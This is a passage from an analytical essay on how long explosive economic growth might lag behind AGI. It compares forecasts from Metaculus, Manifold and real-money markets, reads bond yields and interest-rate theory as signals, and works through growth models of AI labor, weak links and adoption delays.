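| US employment-to-population ratio | Early 2025 | 47.6% | 23.4% to 59.7% | 16 |
| | July 2025 | 37.5% | 24.2% to 52.5% | 23 |
| | Autumn 2025 | 41.2% | 25% to 56.3% | 27 |
| | October 2026 | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |

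The growth median fell by a fifth between October 2024 and October 2026. The upper quartile halved after June 2025, to 11.6%, and three new forecasters alone can't explain that drop. The June 2025 distribution put a little over 40% of the probability on growth above 11.6%. To bring that down to 25%, the newcomers would need about 40% of the total weight, even if they gave growth above 11.6% no chance. Some earlier forecasters must have lowered their numbers, or their old forecasts dropped out.

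The median lag was 3.43 years in autumn 2024 and 3.35 in July 2026. If the lower forecast for explosive growth soon after AGI reflects a real change of view, the lag should have become longer. The people who update their forecasts on one question don't seem to be updating them on the other.

The forecast employment ratio also moved in a surprising direction, falling from 47.6% to 39.7%. If forecasters had come to expect slower adoption after AGI, they would have lowered their growth forecasts and *raised* the employment ratio, since companies that are slow to use AI also keep their workers. Forecasters now seem to expect AGI to eliminate more jobs and produce less growth than they did two years ago. This is possible if, for instance, they expect a collapse in wages to depress spending. But the big drop in the employment ratio came as the number of forecasters rose from 16 to 23, so newcomers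 with different opinions are a simpler explanation.

### The Labor Hub since its launch

The Labor Hub opened in April 2026, just as the AGI date was moving earlier. The AGI median had been September 2032 on 15 March, according to Longterm Wiki, and it was April 2030 by early December. If the Hub's forecasters had reacted to the same news, they should have come to expect more disruption by 2035. The next table compares the medians that Metaculus announced at launch with the dashboards of 5 June and 5 December. The number of forecasters is in parentheses where it is known:

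| Forecast for 2035 | April | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployment rate | 6.1% | 4.8% (29) | 3.9% (50) |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 12% | 11.6% (30) | 10.5% (54) |
| Employment, change since 2025 | about −3% | −2.0% (37) | −2.2% (61) |
| Average weekly hours | 34 | 35.5 (31) | 36.5 (47) |
| Labor productivity, change since 2025 | +25.2% | +25.1% (28) | +27.5% (42) |
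| Labor share of national income | 55.6% | 57.1% (28) | 55.7% (50) |

Most of the forecasts became milder. The forecast for long-term unemployment changed the most, falling by more than a third. Forecasters first expected about a sixfold rise from the 0.99% rate that Metaculus gave at launch, but by December they expected about a fourfold rise.

The AGI forecast implies the opposite. According to 80,000 Hours, the February forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which implies roughly a one-third chance by November 2030. By October, the chance of AGI by November 2030 had risen to half. Combined with the median forecast for employment after AGI, this increase should have raised the chance of a 30% fall in employment by late 2035 from about 17% to 25%. But the lower quartile of the Hub's employment forecast only moved from −10.4% in June to −11.3% in December, although some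 of the change in the forecast AGI date may have come before June.

New entrants could account for much of the fall in the long-term unemployment forecast. At least 21 of the 50 December forecasters weren't among the 29 in June. If the original 29 kept their forecasts and medians behaved like averages, the newcomers would need an average forecast of about 2.7% to bring the overall figure down to 3.9%. That would be an ordinary forecast for someone who expects AI to cause moderate trouble. The tournament's prize for good comments, open until 1 September according to *Labor Automation Tournament*, may also have attracted people who know a lot about labor markets but don't follow the AGI question.

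A change in views about adoption is a weaker explanation. In June, the median forecast was that 67.1% of US workers would use AI daily in 2035. In December it was 66.9%, even though the number of forecasters had risen from 29 to 62. The 2030 forecast also stayed at about 52%. Daily use doesn't measure whether companies are replacing staff, so forecasters could still have become more skeptical about that, but they raised their productivity forecast when such skepticism should have lowered it.

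Forecasters may instead have changed their minds about what happens to people who lose their jobs. If they now expect more of these people to retire, study or stop looking for work, their long-term unemployment forecast can fall while their employment forecast barely changes, as happened between June and December.

The Hub's forecasts for individual occupations are less reassuring. Between June and December, the 2035 median fell for nine of the 15 occupations. It fell from −2.8% to −9.7% for financial specialists and from −0.8% to −7.9% for designers. Forecasters who had come to expect faster AI progress might well make such changes. But the median also fell from +8.2% to −1.8% for restaurant servers, and it rose from −9.0% to −5.2% for lawyers, who are presumably more exposed to AI.

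The forecasts that assume AI benchmarks stagnate are the best evidence of a link to AI progress. In June, the median forecast for employment in 2035 was 1.9 points lower without this assumption than with it. By December, the difference had grown to 2.9 points, and the difference for 2030 had grown from 0.3 to 1.8 points. Forecasters thus came to attribute more job losses to AI progress during the same months in which the AGI date moved earlier. However, the change for 2035 amounts to only about 1.8 million jobs, and most of it comes from a more optimistic employment forecast for a world in which AI stagnates. The number of people making that forecast rose from 29 to 48, so this change too could be the effect of new entrants.

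## The same comparison on prediction markets

Traders on Manifold expect explosive growth about ten years earlier than Metaculus forecasters do, but they expect AGI at roughly the same time. Their prices therefore imply a shorter lag between AGI and explosive growth, although very few people have traded on growth. The real-money markets on AGI and jobs end too soon to show what traders expect after AGI. Bonds run for much longer, and their prices moved a lot in 2026.

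### Manifold's prices for growth and AGI

Barnett, who made the bet with Caplan, also created Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* markets. They cover the same event as the 130% question on Metaculus, each with a different deadline. These were the prices in mid-2025:

| Deadline | Price | Traders | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% | 19 | Ṁ1,312 |
| Before 2035 | 25% | 44 | Ṁ4,140 |
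| Before 2040 | 36% | n/a | n/a |
| Before 2043 | 45% | 30 | Ṁ1,303 |

Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000 of play money, so the total traded on the 2043 market was little more than one new user receives. Between the last two deadlines, the price rises by three percentage points a year. At that pace it would pass 50% in 2044, whereas the Metaculus median is January 2055.

Manifold's *AGI When?* is far busier, with 1,100 traders and Ṁ1.1 million traded. It resolves to the year in which an AI passes a demanding Turing test, and it doesn't require a robot. The page shows an average, which a few very late dates can raise a lot. In April 2025 it showed 2031, but one trader noticed that the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, so the median was 2029 at the latest.

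Manifold's average rose to 2032 by December 2025, 2036 by March 2026 and 2046 by May. The last option, 2049, also covers all later years. If the other options average about 2032, traders must have put around 80% on 2049 or later to produce the May figure. The Metaculus AGI date was moving earlier at the time, so the jump probably has little to do with AI progress. Commenters point out that nobody seems to have planned such a test, and that developers have little reason to train an AI to deceive the judges. The price may partly reflect doubts that the test will ever take place.

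Manifold also has a copy of the Metaculus AGI question, with the same criteria. In April 2026 its average was 2036.4, from 23 traders. The four dates used earlier to represent the Metaculus distribution (2027, 2029, 2033 and 2050) average almost 2035, so the two crowds may agree, even though Manifold's average is about six years later than the Metaculus median. Manifold's median could also be later than Metaculus's, since The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* described Manifold traders as evenly split on whether AGI will come before or after 2036.

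### How often AGI would have to bring explosive growth

If explosive growth can only follow AGI, dividing the price for growth by the chance of AGI before the same deadline gives the share of those AGI futures in which growth must already have exploded. The chances of AGI in this table are rough estimates, because most of the sources give only an average, a median or quartiles:

| Source of the AGI dates | AGI before 2035 | Share with explosive growth | AGI before 2043 | Share with explosive growth |
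|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI When?*, spring 2025 | 80% | 31% | 92% | 49% |
| Metaculus distribution, October 2026 | 68% | 37% | 83% | 54% |
| Even odds of AGI before 2036 | 47% | 53% | 65% | 69% |

The middle row is best for comparing the two sites, since the average on Manifold's copy fits the Metaculus distribution. The Metaculus growth forecast gives about 22% before 2035 and 34% before 2043. Using those figures would change the shares in that row to 32% and 41%. The two crowds hardly differ on growth before 2035, but Manifold traders give it a much higher chance in the following eight years. Subtracting medians gives a lag of about 14 years on Manifold and 24 on Metaculus.

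The 54% for Manifold is also close to the 58% on Metaculus' fifteen-year question. But the growth prices are more than a year older than the AGI distribution, and these markets hold so little money that one determined trader could have moved any of their prices.

Manifold's *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved* directly covers the lag between AGI and a doubling of US output. The market has one trader and nearly flat odds, from 8% for one year to 11% for each of years four to ten. It also doesn't adjust for inflation, so rising prices alone could double measured output.

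Another Manifold market, whose creator was still drafting the rules, would include part of the economic change in its definition of AGI. A system that is slower and more expensive than a person wouldn't count, and using an AI worker would have to make sense in many cases where a company would otherwise hire someone. Under this definition, much of the fall in costs would come before AGI, so the lag between AGI and economic transformation should be shorter.

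### Real-money contracts

Kalshi's main AGI contract depends on what OpenAI announces. An undated listing on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* page showed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The October 2026 Metaculus distribution gives about 42% for AGI before 2030. This match is weak evidence that the two forecasts agree, because OpenAI might announce AGI early to impress investors, and the contract would pay nothing if another company reached AGI first.

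Polymarket has a similar contract, which ends on 31 December 2026. By June, it had a trading volume of $78,000 from 504 traders, according to the data site Struct. A contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of that month had about 40 times the volume.

The unemployment contracts also trade little, and most cover short periods. In February 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 37% chance that unemployment would exceed 5% that year and a 4% chance that it would exceed 10%. They had traded $189,000, according to *AI Employment Futures* (2026), an interactive tool for exploring scenarios. Polymarket's contract on peak unemployment in 2026 had a volume of $64,000.

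We can learn almost nothing about jobs after AGI from these prices. The contracts for 2026 end more than a year before even the lower quartile of the AGI forecast, March 2028. Until then, a recession or a change in interest rates is likely to matter more than AGI. Kalshi also has contracts on unemployment in 2029, but there is a better-than-even chance that AGI won't have arrived by then, and employers would have had little time to react if it had. Also, people who give up looking for work wouldn't count as unemployed.

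A private bet from August 2026 is more useful. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. They are risking $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. At these odds, MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

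The Metaculus distribution gives about a 63% chance of AGI by the end of 2033. If 15% growth in the United States needs AGI, it would have to follow in about a third of the cases where AGI arrives by then for the bet to be fair. Manifold traders gave a 25% chance to 30% growth in the whole world by a deadline only one year later. Growth that fast worldwide is much harder to reach than 15% in the United States, so Moll presumably thinks the Manifold price is far too high.

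### Why long-range prices can differ from beliefs

Long bets tie up money, which is part of the problem. In July 2025, Manifold traders gave a 3% chance to 30% growth before 2027, which almost nobody could have believed. But someone who bought No at 97 would have waited about 18 months to make 3, a return of roughly 2% a year, and could probably have made more on other markets.

Suppose a real-money market now had a 45% price for explosive growth before 2043, and a trader thought the chance was 15%, like the Metaculus forecasters on Caplan's bet. The No side would cost 55 cents, and she would expect it to pay 85 cents on average. That 55% gain over 16 years is only 2.7% a year. A ten-year US government bond paid 5.07% in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Unless the market paid interest on her stake, she would do better to buy the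 bond, even though she thinks the market price is three times what it should be.

A Yes contract would pay out when money matters least to its holder. Suppose a trader believes the chance of explosive growth is 45%, but expects to be three times richer if it happens, so that each dollar would then be worth a third as much to him. He should pay no more than about 21 cents for a contract that pays a dollar, because 0.45 ÷ 3 = 0.15, and 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.55) is about 0.21. If every trader thought as he does, the price would be less than half the probability they believed was right.

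The private bets avoid some of this. Caplan and Barnett set their stakes in shares, which might grow along with the economy. MacAskill and Moll's group adjusts its stakes for inflation and requires no money up front. Bettors can use their money in the meantime, but each side has to trust the other to pay after more than seven years. This arrangement also doesn't help a winner who is already so rich that the prize hardly matters.

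### Interest rates as a forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the same idea about the value of future money in an argument they made in January 2023 and developed in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise years before the boom. Expecting human extinction would have the same effect, since there would be no future to save for.

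In its simplest textbook form, the relationship is

r = ρ + p + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth they expect in their own consumption. The last term, γ, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With 1% impatience, no risk of extinction, 2% growth and γ equal to 1, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

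Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in early 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either considered transformative AI unlikely for decades or were badly underestimating it.

Uncertainty makes the expected rise much smaller, though. A 50% chance that money will be worthless in 30 years, because people are either dead or have everything they want, would halve the value of a bond that pays out only then. That would raise the bond's yearly return by just 2.3 percentage points. The forecast chance of explosive growth by 2055 on the 130% question is also about 50%. Low rates are therefore good evidence against a near-certain boom but weaker evidence against an even chance of one.

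### Objections to the interest-rate argument

An investor who expects AGI soon may not bet on higher rates, since the profit could come too late to be useful. Rates might then stay low until millions of ordinary savers changed their plans. But the investor could still profit before AGI if others came to share her view, which is how early buyers of Nvidia shares made money.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula depends on what people expect to consume. If output grew very rapidly because companies were building data centers and robots, most households might not be richer for years.

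Growth might also make a small group rich. In a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). This could happen if owners of risky assets, such as shares in AI companies, take most of the gains. People who fear losing their wages would then want more safe savings and accept a low return to get them.

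The best evidence on how bond traders react to AI news also goes against the simple argument. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Yields on long-term government bonds (the yearly returns buyers get) fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which the Metaculus AGI date moved earlier.

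If the formula is right, these traders reacted to faster AI progress by expecting *less* growth in consumption, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. With γ equal to 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations. For example, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI could make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances.

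The result is fairly fragile. It is statistically significant over three weeks on either side of a release, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once, but not over six weeks. The type of model may matter too. Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Perhaps traders expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

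### What rates did in 2026

In late March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth weren't showing up in interest rates, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Real rates then rose sharply. In early December, ten-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). A few days earlier, EconoTimes reported a yield of 2.91%, up 1.06 points from a year before.

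Assuming γ equals 1, a rise of that size would make sense if investors had gone from ruling out a boom to seeing a 15% chance of being three times richer in ten years than otherwise. To be that much richer by the end of 2036, they would need 30% growth to start by about mid-2032 and continue. If the probability on the 130% question rises evenly from 2027, it implies roughly a 15% chance of a first year of 30% growth by mid-2032. So if AI explained the whole rise, the bond market and Metaculus would now imply roughly the same chance of a boom.

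The rise has many other explanations. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links it to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. By August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds that year, about twice as much as in all of 2025, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (金融界, 2026). This borrowing is itself a bet on AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the five largest US technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. But the borrowing raises rates by increasing demand for loans, even if households don't expect to get richer.

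Central banks are another cause. In late November, traders expected both the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank to raise rates in December, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). Over the year, the two-year US bond yield rose by 1.34 percentage points and the ten-year yield by only 0.96. If investors had mainly been preparing for a boom in the 2030s, the ten-year yield should have risen more.

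Some analysts think investors expect stronger growth. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports this view from a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks traders are becoming confident that decades of weak growth are over. But that is a much milder change than explosive growth. With γ equal to 1 in the formula, one extra percentage point of expected growth would raise real rates by one point, which is nearly the whole increase.

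## How long the lag could plausibly be

Depending on which crowd forecasts one combines, explosive growth follows AGI after about three years, after about 25 years, or not at all. Economic models can produce all three results. The models differ mainly in how quickly AI labor multiplies and how much work still needs people.

### When companies can buy more labor

Companies can turn output into more machines but not into more workers. Economists often describe production with the formula

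Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L is labor, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and A is the level of technology. If capital doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by only 23%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. They help at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use them.

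AI that could do any job would turn labor into something companies can buy. Doubling both labor and capital doubles output, which pays for the next doubling. Davidson thinks a similar loop operated for most of history, when more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. After about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer meant more people. Growth per person then settled at about 2% a year. AI workers could restart the loop, because more output would again mean more workers.

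Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out when such a loop makes growth accelerate. The condition is

r + d > 1

Doubling everything companies can buy multiplies output by 2^d, and doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^r. Estimates for the United States put r at about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually makes technology about 25% better. When companies can buy only capital, d is about 0.3 and the sum of d and r is 0.62, so growth doesn't accelerate. When they can also buy labor, d is about 1 and the sum is 1.32, so growth keeps accelerating even though ideas get harder to find.

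How fast the economy grows depends on the price of an AI worker. In a simpler version of the model, with no new ideas at all, Erdil and Besiroglu get a long-run growth rate of about

g = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

where s is the share of output that goes into investment and c is the cost in dollars of the computing power for one AI worker. If s is 20%, the formula gives these growth rates:

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth a year |
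|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $50,000 | 13% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $5,000 | 65% |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at $15,000, which is just low enough for explosive growth. They assume that AI software will be as efficient as the human brain, and that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Some estimates for the brain are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000. The price of computing power has been halving about every 2.5 years, so the cost would take around eight years to fall back to $15,000, unless better software lowered it sooner.

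Robots add to the cost. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 per industrial robot. If half of all AI workers needed one, the average cost per worker would be $65,000 and growth would be 11%. The formula also leaves out wear and tear. If the equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output to grow by 30%.

These are long-run rates, and it takes time to reach them because AI workers are few at first. Suppose that they equal 1% of the human workforce when AGI arrives, that each does as much as a person, and that buildings and equipment keep up. With no other source of growth, the wait depends on how fast the AI workforce expands:

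| Growth of the AI workforce each year | First year of 30% economic growth |
|---|---|
| 200% (triples) | 4th |
| 100% (doubles) | 7th |
| 50% | 14th |
| 35% | 23rd |
| 25% | Never |

So the same simple economy can produce a short lag, a long one or none. The lag also depends on how many AI workers there are at the start. If they began at 5% of the human workforce and tripled every year, explosive growth would come in the third year. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, or roughly 3% of the world's workforce. There is more hardware now, but much of it is used for other things.

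Even people who take explosive growth seriously are cautious about predicting it. Davidson gives it more than a one-in-three chance if AI robots can replace all human labor. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it about as likely as not this century if AI can automate nearly everything. The Metaculus crowd gave 58% on the fifteen-year question, so it was slightly more confident about 15 years than these economists are about a much longer period.

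### When some work still needs people

Suppose a town has 100 workers who repair houses. Each repair takes one worker a day to plan and a day to build, so 50 people plan, 50 build, and the town completes 50 repairs a day. If AI takes over all the planning, the planners become builders and the town completes 100 repairs a day. Better AI planning can't raise that number further, because there are only 100 builders.

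If output took two years to double, growth would average 41% a year, which is explosive, but over 20 years it would average 3.5%, which hardly anyone would notice. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), which models how quickly an economy can absorb automation, uses a capacity for adjustment of about 2.6% of the workforce a year. At that speed, retraining the 50 planners would take 19 years.

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies them with a model based on US data since 1950, in which extra output from one task is a poor substitute for missing output from another. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. No real economy could do that, but growth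 would have to pass 30% before then. If AGI arrives in 2030, this extreme case would fit a lag of somewhat under 30 years.

The dates from such models aren't very reliable. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes an earlier version of the paper in which a growth explosion might be detectable only after 2100. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the fastest growth that Jones and Tonetti consider is 13% by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. The model's historical data also come from a period when no machine could learn most human jobs, so they may not be a good guide to what happens after AGI.

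History shows that a huge improvement in one kind of task can do little for overall productivity. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

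Davidson replies that weak links may take a long time to matter. If only carers had to be human, other goods and services could multiply for years before care made up most of the economy. Davidson adds that people could reorganize work to avoid a weak link, or put enormous numbers of AI researchers to work on automating it.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that the last tasks to go are the most valuable, so steady automation can produce very little growth at first and an explosion later. The town's rule, applied to an economy with many tasks, shows how. If people can move freely to whatever work is left, halving the share of work that needs them doubles output. Suppose that half of all work still needs people when AGI arrives:

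| Share of all work automated each year | Growth in the first year | First year of 30% growth | If a fifth of work always needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 25% | 2nd | 2nd |
| 5 percentage points | 11% | 7th | Never; growth peaks at 25% |
| 2 percentage points | 4% | 22nd | Never; growth peaks at 10% |

In the bottom row, the economy looks fairly normal for a decade or more before growth becomes explosive in the 22nd year. A long lag therefore doesn't prove that AI has disappointed. The last column also shows that the speed of automation matters as much as how far it can go. A permanent need for people prevents explosive growth if automation is slow, but not if it is very fast.

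*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking will be the last weak link, and that the 1% of work that is essential oversight would hold back growth even if AI did the rest. By the town's rule, though, output could still rise a hundredfold before that 1% stopped it, which is enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30% a year. AI that people can't trust to work alone would be a more serious problem. Erdil and Besiroglu think a quarter of tasks might then need people, which could be enough to prevent explosive growth if tasks are very poor substitutes for one another.

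### Building, regulation and reorganization

If a power plant takes five years to plan and build while the economy grows by 30% a year, it will open in an economy 3.7 times as large as when the planning began. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that there is plenty of room for growth, since energy use could increase about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. But that ceiling limits how large the economy can get, rather than how quickly it can grow.

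Their best evidence on speed is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years. Explosive growth would have to be twice as fast as those peak years, and China had the advantage of copying technology that already existed elsewhere. AI could help build things faster, but the world's chip factories and power grids would still have to expand together.

Davidson argues that explosive growth needs only one country to remove the obstacles. But that country would first have to become a large part of the world economy. If it started with 10% of world output and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% in the eighth year.

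Regulation could also slow AI down. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that it prevents explosive growth at 10% to 33%, because governments would have a huge incentive to allow a technology that could multiply output. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite efforts to control them, rather than to nuclear power, which regulation held back. They also point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got around the bans from the 1780s to the 1840s.

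This is a good reason to doubt that regulation could stop AI for a century, but a weaker reason to expect a short lag. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may cause delays. A rule that kept AI out of hospitals for 15 years would hardly affect the odds of explosive growth by 2100, but a few such rules in large industries could easily make the lag longer than three years.

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections and consider each one unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They give five a 10% to 33% chance of preventing it and the other four a 1% to 10% chance. If these were independent chances of about 20% and 5%, the chance that none of the nine would prevent explosive growth would be about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even because they think the obstacles are linked. For example, if AI turns out to be good at solving problems, it will probably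 overcome several of them at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls both this review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods.

The slow spread of earlier technologies is probably the best argument for a long lag. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't get their big gain in productivity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, most factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, which still drove all the machines through belts and shafts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. Similarly, American businesses started buying computers in the 1950s, but productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

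Part of the delay comes from how productivity is measured. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes the productivity J-curve. Companies first spend heavily on new processes and skills, and official figures miss much of this investment. Measured productivity therefore looks weak until the benefits arrive.

The lag could be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. An AI that can do any office job could write the new procedures, retrain the staff and move the company's data. It could also run new companies that have no old procedures to replace. But it couldn't make a licensing board meet sooner or persuade a hospital's patients to trust it.

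Automated research might shorten some of these waits, for example by designing cheaper robots. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several things that could slow that research, including a shortage of data, too little computing power for experiments and AI's poor judgment about which experiments are worth running. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI has to become both more capable and cheaper to run for an intelligence explosion to happen. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need human researchers limit progress, and the number of automated researchers can't grow if it only gets more capable.

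### Why some estimates are so low

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have very little effect on growth over the next ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates the gain in total factor productivity, the part of output that more labor and capital can't explain. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost savings on those tasks, and gets a gain of at most 0.66% over the whole decade.

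Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% gain depends mostly on the share of tasks that AI can do profitably. He assumes this will be only about 5% within ten years, according to MIT Sloan, which implies average savings of about 13% on each of those tasks. When he includes the extra investment that AI would bring, the gain in total output is 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same method with a wider range of occupations. Its estimate is a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

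Much bolder assumptions wouldn't produce explosive growth in Acemoglu's formula either. If AI affected half of the economy and halved costs there, the formula would give a 25% gain over ten years, or 2.3% a year. His method measures a one-time saving on existing work, so it leaves out the loop in which output buys more AI labor. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the method also leaves out the most important effects, such as faster research.

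The method also takes AI's abilities as fixed. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested what happens when they improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Using these results in Acemoglu's framework, Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years.

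That is about 1.8% a year, which would be a historic boom but far short of explosive growth. The experiment also gives some support to the weak-links idea. Larger models produced better work on their own, but people did not produce better work when they used larger models, so the users seem to have held the models back. AI also helped much less with tasks that involved several steps and other software, although the participants had only a basic chatbot.

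O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates of AI's effect on output often consider only recent models, while high ones assume AGI. Acemoglu's figure therefore isn't evidence for a long lag after AGI. It is better evidence against a boom *before* AGI, because AI that adds 0.1% to 2% a year to output would fall far short of causing one.

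### Ability and use in late 2026

AI's abilities have recently grown much faster than its use. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

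Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter and 15% did in May. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and this share hadn't grown.

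These figures show that a jump in AI ability doesn't quickly change how most people work. They are weaker evidence about the effect on the economy. Competition can push companies to pass savings on to customers, so a company may become more productive without becoming more profitable. And the share of companies that report an effect doesn't measure its size.

Changes in the job market are hard to interpret too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it wasn't linked to whether employers had adopted AI.

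The slow adoption of today's AI may not carry over to AGI, because a small gain in reliability can make a big difference to how useful a system is. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and the person has to start again if the attempt fails:

| AI's success rate | Average hours of human work |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10 |
| 2.5% | 10.8 |
| 41.3% | 6.9 |
| 95% | 1.5 |

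At 2.5%, using the AI wastes time. At 41.3%, it saves about a third of the work, but the company still needs nearly as many skilled people and has to get used to frequent failures. At 95%, one person can do the work of almost seven. Companies could therefore have good reasons to adopt today's systems slowly and better ones much faster.

Some obstacles, such as licensing rules and a shortage of chips, would remain even with a perfectly reliable system. Davidson also expects some warning before explosive growth. Manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution had much effect on total output. He cites seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus for signs of approaching explosive growth in US data up to 2014. Five found none, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. This made Davidson doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040, although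 the data are from well before today's AI.

### Three delays

The lag between AGI and explosive growth consists of the time it takes for AI labor to become affordable, for companies to deploy it widely, and for the results to show up in output. These three delays can partly overlap.

The delay before AI labor becomes affordable could be zero for office work, because cheap software might be doing most office jobs before any robot passes the model-car test. But the first system to pass all four tests could be far too expensive for ordinary use. If it cost a thousand times too much, falling hardware prices alone would take 25 years to close the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that software improvements halve the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition every 9 to 16 months. If software improvements cut the cost of running AGI as quickly, then together with falling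 hardware prices they would close the gap in six to nine years, or in two to three years if the system cost ten times too much.

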